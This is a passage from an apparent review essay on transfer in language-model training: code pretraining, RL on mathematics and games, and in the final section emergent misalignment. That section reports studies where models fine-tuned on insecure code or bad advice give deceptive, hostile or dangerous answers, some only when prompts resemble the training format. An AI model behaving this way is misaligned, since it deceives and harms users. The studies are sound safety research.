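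### What the active ingredient might be

Zhao and colleagues propose that models benefit from text with clearly structured reasoning, whether or not it contains code. To find such text, they trained a simple classifier on 200,000 samples each of code and other text, then ran it on their mathematics data. It selected mathematics laid out like code.

Their example task is to find every whole number n for which n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution has labelled steps, with the working indented beneath them. One step shows that n³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n² + n + 1, and the next uses this to replace n⁵ with n².

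They replaced part of the ordinary mathematics data with text of this kind, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 per cent. Scores rose by 23.17 per cent on MATH and 30.05 per cent on CollegeMath, but fell by 6.29 per cent on GSM8K. Programming scores fell by only about 1 per cent.

These are relative changes again, and training on mathematics to improve mathematics is near transfer. Besides differing in layout, the selected texts were more than five times as long as the samples in the MATH dataset and had more steps in their derivations. Models may learn more from a long, complete solution than from a short one, however it is indented. Comparing the selected texts with equally long and detailed solutions in plain paragraphs would show whether the layout itself matters.

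In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the code used to train models. They ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of their examples is a short Python program that removes the vowels from a word and puts a full stop before each remaining letter. They made versions with meaningless variable names, with nonsense words in place of Python's keywords, and with irrelevant or misleading comments. They also rewrote the program as pseudocode (an informal outline such as "IF not vowel THEN append"), as a flowchart, and as numbered steps in plain English.

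Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as or better than real code on tasks other than writing code. Corrupted code was also competitive. The plain-English steps generally did worst, even though they described the same procedure. This suggests that the models benefited more from a compact, regular layout than from the program's meaning, and that code didn't have to run to help.

It's less clear that the models learned to reason from the code. They had all been pretrained already, so fine-tuning may have brought out existing habits, as random rewards did in the reinforcement learning experiments. If code full of nonsense words works nearly as well as real code, the models are probably not learning the program's logic.

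Waheed and colleagues also conclude that disrupting the structure of code does more harm than disrupting its meaning. But they count pseudocode and flowcharts as structural changes, and these often did no harm. The damage presumably came from other structural changes, such as removing all the spaces or rewriting the code as prose.

Their evidence that code helps at all is mixed. They compared each model before fine-tuning with versions fine-tuned on code, ordinary language, or an equal mix of the two. Code or the mix came first on 64 per cent of the language tasks. But two of the four versions were fine-tuned on at least some code, so one of them would come first half the time by chance, or two-thirds of the time if any fine-tuning beats none. Their result for mathematics and code understanding is more convincing, with code or the mix coming first on 86 per cent of tasks.

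Experiments with abstract data also suggest that structure helps. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models with up to 1.3 billion parameters learned ordinary language, code and informal mathematics better after starting with data generated by simple algorithms, which made up 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the total. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), brief training on an abstract memory task helped small models answer questions that require several facts in sequence. These data contain no English explanations or useful programs, so neither can be essential to the benefit. But the benefit may not be reliable, since the results of nested-bracket training varied so much between seeds and languages.

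More structure isn't always better, either. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world with 64 entities and 8 relations. A small model saw every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in multi-step chains of reasoning. With a fixed budget, a mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. As the chains got longer, the best mixture generally contained more single facts, probably because each long chain uses more of the budget. Zhao and colleagues tried only one level of replacement, so their result can't show how much structured mathematics would be too much.

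### Fine-tuning on code

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six models that already followed instructions on 1,706 Python problems and averaged the results over three seeds. Average scores on five question-answering tests rose for all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Mathematics scores rose for four models, but one model lost 3 points.

Programming improved on only three of the six models, which weakens the case that this is far transfer. Qwen3 lost 6.5 points in programming while its question answering improved, so better programming skill can hardly explain its gains on science questions. A change in how the model presents its answers is at least as likely an explanation. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no comparison model trained on an equal number of examples without code.

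The gains were also concentrated in a few tests. Yu and colleagues trained 60 further versions, each on a single type of code, and all 60 improved their average on question answering. In a check with one seed, only 45 still improved when the average excluded ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA, both multiple-choice tests.

The most useful type of code varied from model to model. Routine implementation problems raised Llama 3.1's score on medium-difficulty mathematics by 7.6 points, while problems solved by dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from smaller subproblems, lowered it by 2.9. The order was reversed for Llama 3.2. Yu and colleagues made 660 such comparisons without significance tests, and chance alone would probably produce some such reversals.

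Two other papers report different results on whether training on code questions helps with mathematics at all. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), no model fine-tuned on either code or mathematics generalised to the other. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), training on code generally did improve performance in mathematics, but a stronger "teacher" model guided the student model's answers, and changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject of the questions. The student apparently learned some of the teacher's mathematical ability through the code questions. The same thing could happen in any study where a stronger model writes the code examples.

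### Why the pretraining studies disagree

The studies define code differently. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup languages, which describe how a document should look, as code. More than half of their markup files were in Markdown, a format that programmers mostly use for instructions and notes in plain English. When they trained models only on code, replacing a fifth of it with markup improved reasoning by 2.8 per cent, and replacing 15 per cent with notebooks, discussions of bugs and programming questions improved it by 6.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues would have put much of this material in their mixed domain.

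This fits the view that explanations matter more than code. However, the largest gain, 9 per cent, came from replacing a tenth of the code with machine-written Python problems that had passed formal checks. If these problems contain little explanation, the quality of the code must matter in its own right. The dataset is private, so other researchers can't check how much explanation it contains.

The experiments also differ in what the code replaces. Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange from their ordinary text, so their baseline was trained on very little code of any kind. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model without standalone code was still trained on plenty of code mixed with explanations, plus extra mathematics. Code could easily help in the first experiment, which compares some code with almost none, but not in the second, which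 adds more code to a corpus that already has some.

The two teams also measured reasoning differently. Aryabumi and colleagues' eleven reasoning tests mostly cover common sense and reading, and none covers mathematics. They count ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, as reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues count it as general knowledge. Comparing only the headline results for "reasoning" therefore means comparing different abilities. But the choice of tests can't fully explain the different results, because both teams used HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and Zhao and colleagues found that code lowered the score on it by 2.39 per cent.

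Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to code mixed with explanations, but they trained both of the models they compared on this material, so they never measured its effect. They could test their explanation by training a third model without the material. If that model reasoned far worse than the others, their explanation would be much stronger.

### A verdict on each version

"Code improves reasoning" covers several claims, and the evidence for them differs widely.

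| Version of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on code improves programming | True, and the effect is large |
| It improves arithmetic and tasks with code-like answers | Well supported in small models, with repeated runs |
| It improves common sense and reading comprehension | Possibly, by a few points at most, and later training may remove most of the gain |
| Giving standalone code a share of a fixed budget improves mathematics | Probably false: scores fell slightly, partly because the model saw less mathematics |
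| Code mixed with explanations improves reasoning | Plausible, but not yet isolated in an experiment |
| Fine-tuning on code improves question answering | Small gains on many models, with answer format not ruled out |
| Pretraining on code improves reasoning in general | Not supported: gains on some tasks come with losses on others |

The controlled pretraining studies used small models by current standards, and larger ones might respond differently. For now, the claim set out earlier, that replacing a quarter of a corpus with code would raise scores on plain-English logic puzzles by at least 3 points, looks unlikely to be true. In the closest experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on a corpus that was a quarter code, and it gained less than 2 points on tests of a different kind.

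## Does reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or games carry over?

If reinforcement learning strengthens a good way of solving problems, the model may use it in every subject. Developers mostly train on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and hope for gains in subjects where it can't.

### From one programming language to another

Transfer between programming languages can fail, even though it is near transfer and so ought to be common. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on competition problems in one programming language at a time, then tested it in Go, PHP and Ruby. Training in the tested language steadily improved the score, but training in one of ten other languages improved it little on average and sometimes lowered it.

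Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned each language more or less separately. Web text is full of translations, but the same program rarely appears in two programming languages. They therefore fine-tuned the Llama base model before the reinforcement learning, using 142,000 code examples in one of three mixtures:

- a single language
- eight languages, with each problem appearing in only one of them
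- eight languages, with each problem appearing in all of them

All three mixtures covered the same 3,111 problems. After reinforcement learning in C++ or Python, the model fine-tuned on every problem in all eight languages did best in Go, PHP and Ruby, none of which were among the eight.

The comparison is fair because the amount of code and the set of problems stayed the same. Fewer than 10 per cent of the programs passed their tests, but the pattern was similar when the models only had to judge whether a program was correct. Equivalent programs in different languages also produced more similar activity inside the model. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected transfer between Python and Ruby, which share so many elements. The elements apparently have to be identical for the model, and a programmer's opinion of what two languages share is a poor guide to whether they are.

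### Two models trained on the same mathematics

Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then tested both models on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. Here are some of the scores:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
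|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 28.8 | 40.9 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
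| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

This is good evidence that a result from one model may not hold for another, but it doesn't show that the model family is the reason. Gemma already followed instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained. Gemma also learned very little mathematics, so there was less to transfer. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the paper gives only one score for each trained model. The ToolUse scores are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests the test had 97 questions. If so, the two models' scores changed by only eight and nine questions.

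The Qwen results are also a partial replication of the study by Huan and colleagues, who used the same base model. They reported a suspiciously low starting score of 10.7 on ACPBench. The model scored 54.3 here, so the low figure probably came from how they ran the test. The gain from training shrinks from about 55 points to 12. They found no losses outside mathematics, but here the scores for following instructions and for telling facts from fabrications both fell by about 7 points.

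Cheng and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they trained a second copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added to the mathematics. Both copies had 200 updates of the same size, so the second trained on less mathematics. Yet it averaged 47.8 on mathematics, compared with 40.9 for the copy trained on mathematics alone. If this held up over several runs, it would be fairly strong evidence that training on programming helps with mathematics.

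### Which strategies survive training

For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen before training and 16 after. Another language model labelled the main strategy in each answer. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. Before training, eight of the 16 answers searched a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two used a third method. After training, all 16 searched a sorted list.

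The trained model also used strategies that the base model had not shown, and these appeared in 12.7 per cent of its answers. They may not be new, because 16 answers from the base model are a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. A second set of 16 answers from the base model would show how often strategies seem new without any training.

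Cheng and colleagues then proved a theorem about a simplified model that answers in two steps. It chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes a strategy more likely if it works on the training problems and less likely if it doesn't. The theorem describes how these changes reach a new problem. With one training problem, the rule is

new probability ∝ old probability × (change on the training problem)^overlap

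The change is the strategy's probability after training divided by its probability before. The overlap measures how similar the two problems are in the model's internal representation. An overlap of 0 means none of the change carries over, and an overlap of 1 means all of it does. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a model has three strategies: algebra, listing the possible cases, and trial and error. Algebra and listing cases both work on the training problem, but trial and error does not. With an overlap of 1, and the same starting preferences on both problems, the probabilities on the new problem might change like this:

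| Strategy | Before training (%) | Partway through (%) | In the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50 | 60 | 62.5 |
| Listing cases | 30 | 36 | 37.5 |
| Trial and error | 20 | 4 | 0 |

If only listing cases works on the new problem, training raises the chance of success from 30 to 37.5 per cent, assuming the model carries out its strategies perfectly. If only trial and error works, the chance falls from 20 per cent to zero. If both work, it falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm another, without the model learning or forgetting how to carry out any strategy. The effect is weaker when the overlap is smaller. With an overlap of 0.5, trial and error would still have a probability of 9 per cent partway through training.

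When many training problems overlap equally with the new one, a strategy that works on 99 out of 100 of them would eventually disappear if training continued indefinitely and another strategy worked on all 100, but real training stops long before that.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's range of strategies further, because it reinforces only those in the example answers. If every example used algebra, listing cases would disappear too. This fits the results for the Gemma model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on written solutions. It got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, although scores of exactly zero on two of them suggest unreadable answers. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested five skills separately, including calculation and listing cases. Reinforcement learning kept the skills more balanced than fine-tuning did, but neither method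 transferred much to tasks that need little reasoning.

The theorem is a plausible account of how training on one subject can help or harm another. But Cheng and colleagues compare it with their benchmark results only in general terms, and a theory that allows both gains and losses will fit almost any table of scores. To test it properly, researchers would have to work out which strategies each benchmark needs and predict before training which scores will fall.

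### A good strategy abandoned

A model can also drop a strategy that training has rewarded. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a Qwen model to work backwards through short programs. For example, if a program replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 31 could have come from 31, 36, 81 or 86, and the model has to find two of these inputs.

After training, the model was about 90 per cent accurate on programs it had never seen, and it worked out the digits step by step in 85 per cent of its answers. Pang and Wang then made the task harder, with longer outputs, more required answers, or programs that change the length of the string. On three of the four harder versions, the model reasoned step by step in fewer than half of its answers. In the rest, it guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent on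 the programs that change the length.

Mixing in an equal number of problems with only one possible input helped. The model then reasoned step by step almost twice as often on the harder versions, and its accuracy rose considerably, even though the added problems were less like the test. Pang and Wang confirmed the main results with repeated runs. They had predicted that problems with a single solution would make deduction more rewarding, and the strategy theory needs more predictions of this kind.

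### Does mathematics transfer best?

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report more favourable results. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries, then tested each copy on the other three subjects. For each of the twelve pairs of training and test subjects, they calculated a minimum accuracy that they could guarantee with high confidence. In nine pairs, this minimum was higher than the base model's accuracy. Training on mathematics worked best and improved all three other subjects, with a gain of 25.9 points in general-knowledge reasoning. The worst result was a loss of 4 points in mathematics after training on database queries.

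For a subject outside the training, the guaranteed minimum is just the accuracy measured on an ordinary test, minus a margin for luck in the choice of questions. With 4,096 questions and 64 answers to each, the margin is about 2.4 points at 95 per cent confidence. It accounts well for that luck, but not for chance in the training, for which the paper lists a single seed, or for an understated baseline. The base model got only 4 per cent of the database questions right, probably in part because it didn't give its answers in the required form.

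General-knowledge reasoning also improved after training on any of the other three subjects. Mathematics helped most, but since all three helped, the improvement may have little to do with the subject matter.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mathematics. They trained small models on 1,000 problems from one of six domains and found that mathematics was among the least transferable. Training on questions about tables raised the score on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Training on an even mixture of all six domains beat training on any one domain on every test.

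The choice of subjects to test may explain part of the disagreement. A 2025 study that introduced the Guru training set, which covers the same six kinds of problem, found that mathematics, programming and science improved readily after training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables mostly needed training of their own. The study linked this to pretraining data, which contains plenty of the first three and little of the others. Training on a given domain will therefore seem to transfer better if the tests cover subjects that improve easily. *Breaking Barriers* (2025), by Chuxuan Hu and colleagues, compared released models with their base models and also trained new ones on single domains. Gains were large on tasks similar to the training but inconsistent elsewhere, and they could vanish where a task needed a different kind of reasoning.

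### Conversation as a control for mathematics

These results don't show how much of the benefit of mathematics training comes from the mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test, because it varied the training prompts and the reward separately. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a model of people's preferences, which was not given the correct answer.

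| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME (2024–2026) | HumanEval (programming) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Only 4.4 per cent of the conversation prompts were about mathematics or statistics; others asked for things like cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. Yet training on them improved mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues interpret the results as transfer in both directions. But the conversation training also serves as an active control, and compared with it, the gain from mathematics training falls from 8.2 points to 0.6 on MATH-500 and from 6.6 to 2.6 on AIME. Two runs of a similar recipe differed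 by 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.5 on AIME, so even the AIME advantage may be partly due to chance.

It is harder to say what the runs have in common. Answer format isn't the main factor, at least on MATH-500. Correct solutions in the wrong form made up only 1.8 per cent of the base model's answers, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent in every run that Yin and colleagues analysed. They suggest that the preference model may reward correct reasoning to some extent.

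Response format affects the scores in the other columns much more. The HumanEval score was 58.5 for the base model, 7.3 after one pass through the mathematics problems, and 81.1 after five. The model is unlikely to have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. On another programming test, a larger base model often wrote line breaks as literal characters, so its programs didn't run. Correcting the line breaks raised its score from 9.8 to 43.1 without any training.

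In the conversation test, about a quarter of the base model's answers ran until they reached the length limit, but only 3 per cent did after training on mathematics. Learning when to stop is useful, but it isn't what people mean by transfer of mathematical reasoning.

A Llama model that already followed instructions had less of this to learn. It started at 43.6 on MATH-500 and finished between 42.6 and 47.8, depending on the training.

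### Training on games

Training on games is the closest match to brain training in people, because the learner practises something with no practical use in the hope of improving at other things. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself and was rewarded only for winning. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and other academic reasoning. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

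| Model | Average before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The 10-point gain from such simple games may not reflect better reasoning. The large gains were all in models that had only been pretrained. The two models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Imitation alone produced more than half of the gain in both Qwen base models.

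Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses, fewer than the 24.5 per cent won by random moves. In Pig Dice, where players decide whether to keep rolling a die, it won 0.2 per cent before training and at least 97.6 per cent after training on any one of the three games. Training on noughts and crosses can't have taught the model the odds of a die, so it had probably learned to follow the rules of a game and state its moves properly.

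Liu and colleagues argue that self-play helps because the opponent changes as the model trains. Training against a fixed opponent helped less, and training against one that played random moves made the model collapse. They also take the collapse as evidence against the explanation in *Spurious Rewards*, that random rewards can strengthen existing habits. But the reward in a game against a random opponent isn't random, since good moves still win more often. A closer control would keep the self-play but choose at random which player gets the reward.

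They also found that, late in training, the model reasoned case by case in 72 per cent of its games and 71 per cent of its mathematics solutions. The similar percentages don't show that the model learned this from the games, because reasoning case by case is a common way to solve mathematics problems.

The main comparisons don't include a model trained on mathematics or conversation, but Yin and colleagues used the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, it reached 78.2 after games, 79.8 after mathematics and 79.2 after conversation. The two teams' scores for the untrained model differ by almost 2 points, so the comparison is rough. Still, three very different kinds of training led to nearly the same score, so the content of the games probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

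*Stratagem* (2026) later tried to strengthen this transfer, responding to the criticism that rewards for winning mostly teach game-specific tricks. It gives more credit to games in which the model's reasoning looks general enough to apply elsewhere, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. Some of the benefit may therefore come from rewarding general reasoning directly, which would work without a game too.

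In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. The trained model scored 63.5 per cent on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated problems, beating the base model and two other versions, one trained on mathematics and one on code. This is much better evidence than a comparison with the base model alone. But many of the Reasoning Gym problems are puzzles, and some are games, so they may be closer to the training games than to the mathematics.

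### New skills or more frequent old ones?

These results are part of a wider dispute. Some researchers think reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason, and others think it mainly makes the model use its existing ways more often. A transfer score can't settle this, because either could produce the same gain. Take an invented test with 100 problems:

| Model | Success rate on problems 1–50 | Success rate on problems 51–100 | Score with one attempt | Problems solved in 100 attempts |
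|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0% | 20 | 50 |
| Existing skill used more often | 80% | 0% | 40 | 50 |
| New skill added | 40% | 40% | 40 | 100 |

Both kinds of training double the score with one attempt, and their results differ only when the models get many attempts at each problem. Researchers call the share of problems solved in N attempts Pass@N. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with a few attempts but solved fewer problems with many, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported the same year that longer training can widen that range.

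Cheng and colleagues found that training could either lower or raise the number of problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, mathematics training doubled Qwen's score with one attempt, but the number of problems it ever solved fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. On the 2025 AIME, that number rose from 23 to 25. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that Qwen rarely got right, the share of problems it ever solved rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Gemma's share rose from 16 to 30 per cent, even though its score with one attempt fell.

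These counts include lucky answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Models don't guess at random, but some of their correct answers will come from faulty reasoning, and checking the reasoning as well can change which model scores higher. On a four-option test such as GPQA, 1,024 attempts are far too many for the count to be meaningful.

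The BoxNet gains don't prove that the models learned a new skill either. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 100. In 1,024 attempts, the base model would have about a 10 per cent chance of solving it, while the trained model would almost certainly succeed. The skill would look new even though the base model already had it. Cheng and colleagues' theorem allows for this, since training can make a rare strategy common if it works on the training problems.

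Someone who asks a model a question only once benefits if the model uses the right skill twice as often. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about transfer. If training mostly changes how often a model uses what it can already do, it should help only on tasks where the base model sometimes succeeds, and it may hurt performance on tasks that need a strategy the model now uses less. Before paying for training, a developer can find out whether the base model sometimes succeeds at the target task by sampling many answers and checking the reasoning behind the correct ones.

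## Does training on safety data make a model safe elsewhere?

Developers hope for far transfer in conduct as well as in skill. They can train a model to behave well in only some of the situations where people will use it, so they rely on that training to improve its conduct in the others. People often confuse this claim with two others. One is that training on bad data in a narrow area worsens a model's conduct broadly. The other is that a model trained to withstand one disturbance, such as blur in photographs, will also withstand others. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence is strongest for the claim about bad data.

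### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceitful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to how far the effect spread. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

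They also trained two control models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned the same insecure code, but the requests included a legitimate purpose for it, such as a class on computer security. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second model is an unusually strict active control because its training data differed from the harmful data only in the requests. So neither coding practice nor insecure code by itself can explain the result.

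A later study found some misalignment in the classroom control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reworded the test questions to resemble the classroom requests. Seven copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time on average, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

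Other teams have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wrong answers in each subject produced misalignment, while correct answers did not, and this held across three random seeds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a different model. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the broader bad behaviour probably drew on something the model had already learned.

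*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models on 168 questions outside their training subjects. It reports misalignment rates of 27 per cent after training on bad medical advice, 35 per cent after bad financial advice and 27 per cent after bad sports advice.

### How much it varies

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and abusive language, with 3,202 questions, and left out any question on the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

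shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50 per cent of its answers before training and 70 per cent after, the shift is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is bad after training.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
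| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Control copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. The differences between models are large, but each model had only one training run per dataset, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. Ministral lost some capability, so part of its shift may come from mistakes. Qwen3.8's result may be near zero because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

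Models trained on insecure code, the original cause of emergent misalignment, gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions at an average rate of 0.00. On the broader test, they still showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the coding versions. Someone who tested an ordinary Llama model on only the eight questions could reasonably have concluded that emergent misalignment doesn't exist.

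The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how the answers are scored, usually by another language model. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. After training on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9 per cent of its answers were scored as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.5 per cent were. Either odd data can itself cause misalignment or the judge wrongly scores odd answers as misaligned, so a study of harmful data needs a control dataset that is just as odd but harmless.

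Even a reliable rate gives little information about which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2.

### Villains and distance

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies less so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent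 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can identify the relevant part of the model before any harmful fine-tuning. In Thorndike's terms, this persona would be the element that insecure code and bad financial advice have in common.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that similarity to the training data explains more. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give worse answers to closer questions. The correlation between distance and how bad the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation. But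 many other layers showed the same pattern, which was almost absent before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment on ordinary questions fell by 52.5 per cent on average. The harm from training on given content depends heavily on how closely its format resembles the test's.

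Their evidence that emergent misalignment isn't a change of character is weaker. When they told the original models to act evil, the correlation between distance and bad answers averaged only −0.08. However, the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the average hides strong trends in opposite directions. Obeying an instruction to be evil may also differ from having learned to be evil.

The two explanations can both be right if the model acts like a villain mainly when a question resembles its harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested answers laid out like code, the rate was 25 per cent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes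 with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but it gave some to versions about fishing trips and seafood dinners. The bad behaviour was more varied than anything in the recipes, so it did transfer, but only to situations that had something in common with the recipes.

### Undoing the damage

Even a small amount of bad data can have wide effects, but a little good data might reverse them. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, even when the examples had nothing to do with safety.

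Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, and about 40 examples of safe advice realigned it. Further training on risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and more risky advice could make the model misaligned again. The study used one model and mostly one dataset, so it doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but it is a good reason to check length in any comparison of good and bad data.

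A model can also do well on the standard test and still give some misaligned answers when the questions are asked differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned copies of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost vanished from the standard test, but when the questions came in a coding format, about 0.4 per cent of answers (about ten in 2,400) were still misaligned. That rate is low, so the good data had clearly helped in both formats.

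### Chat training and agentic tasks

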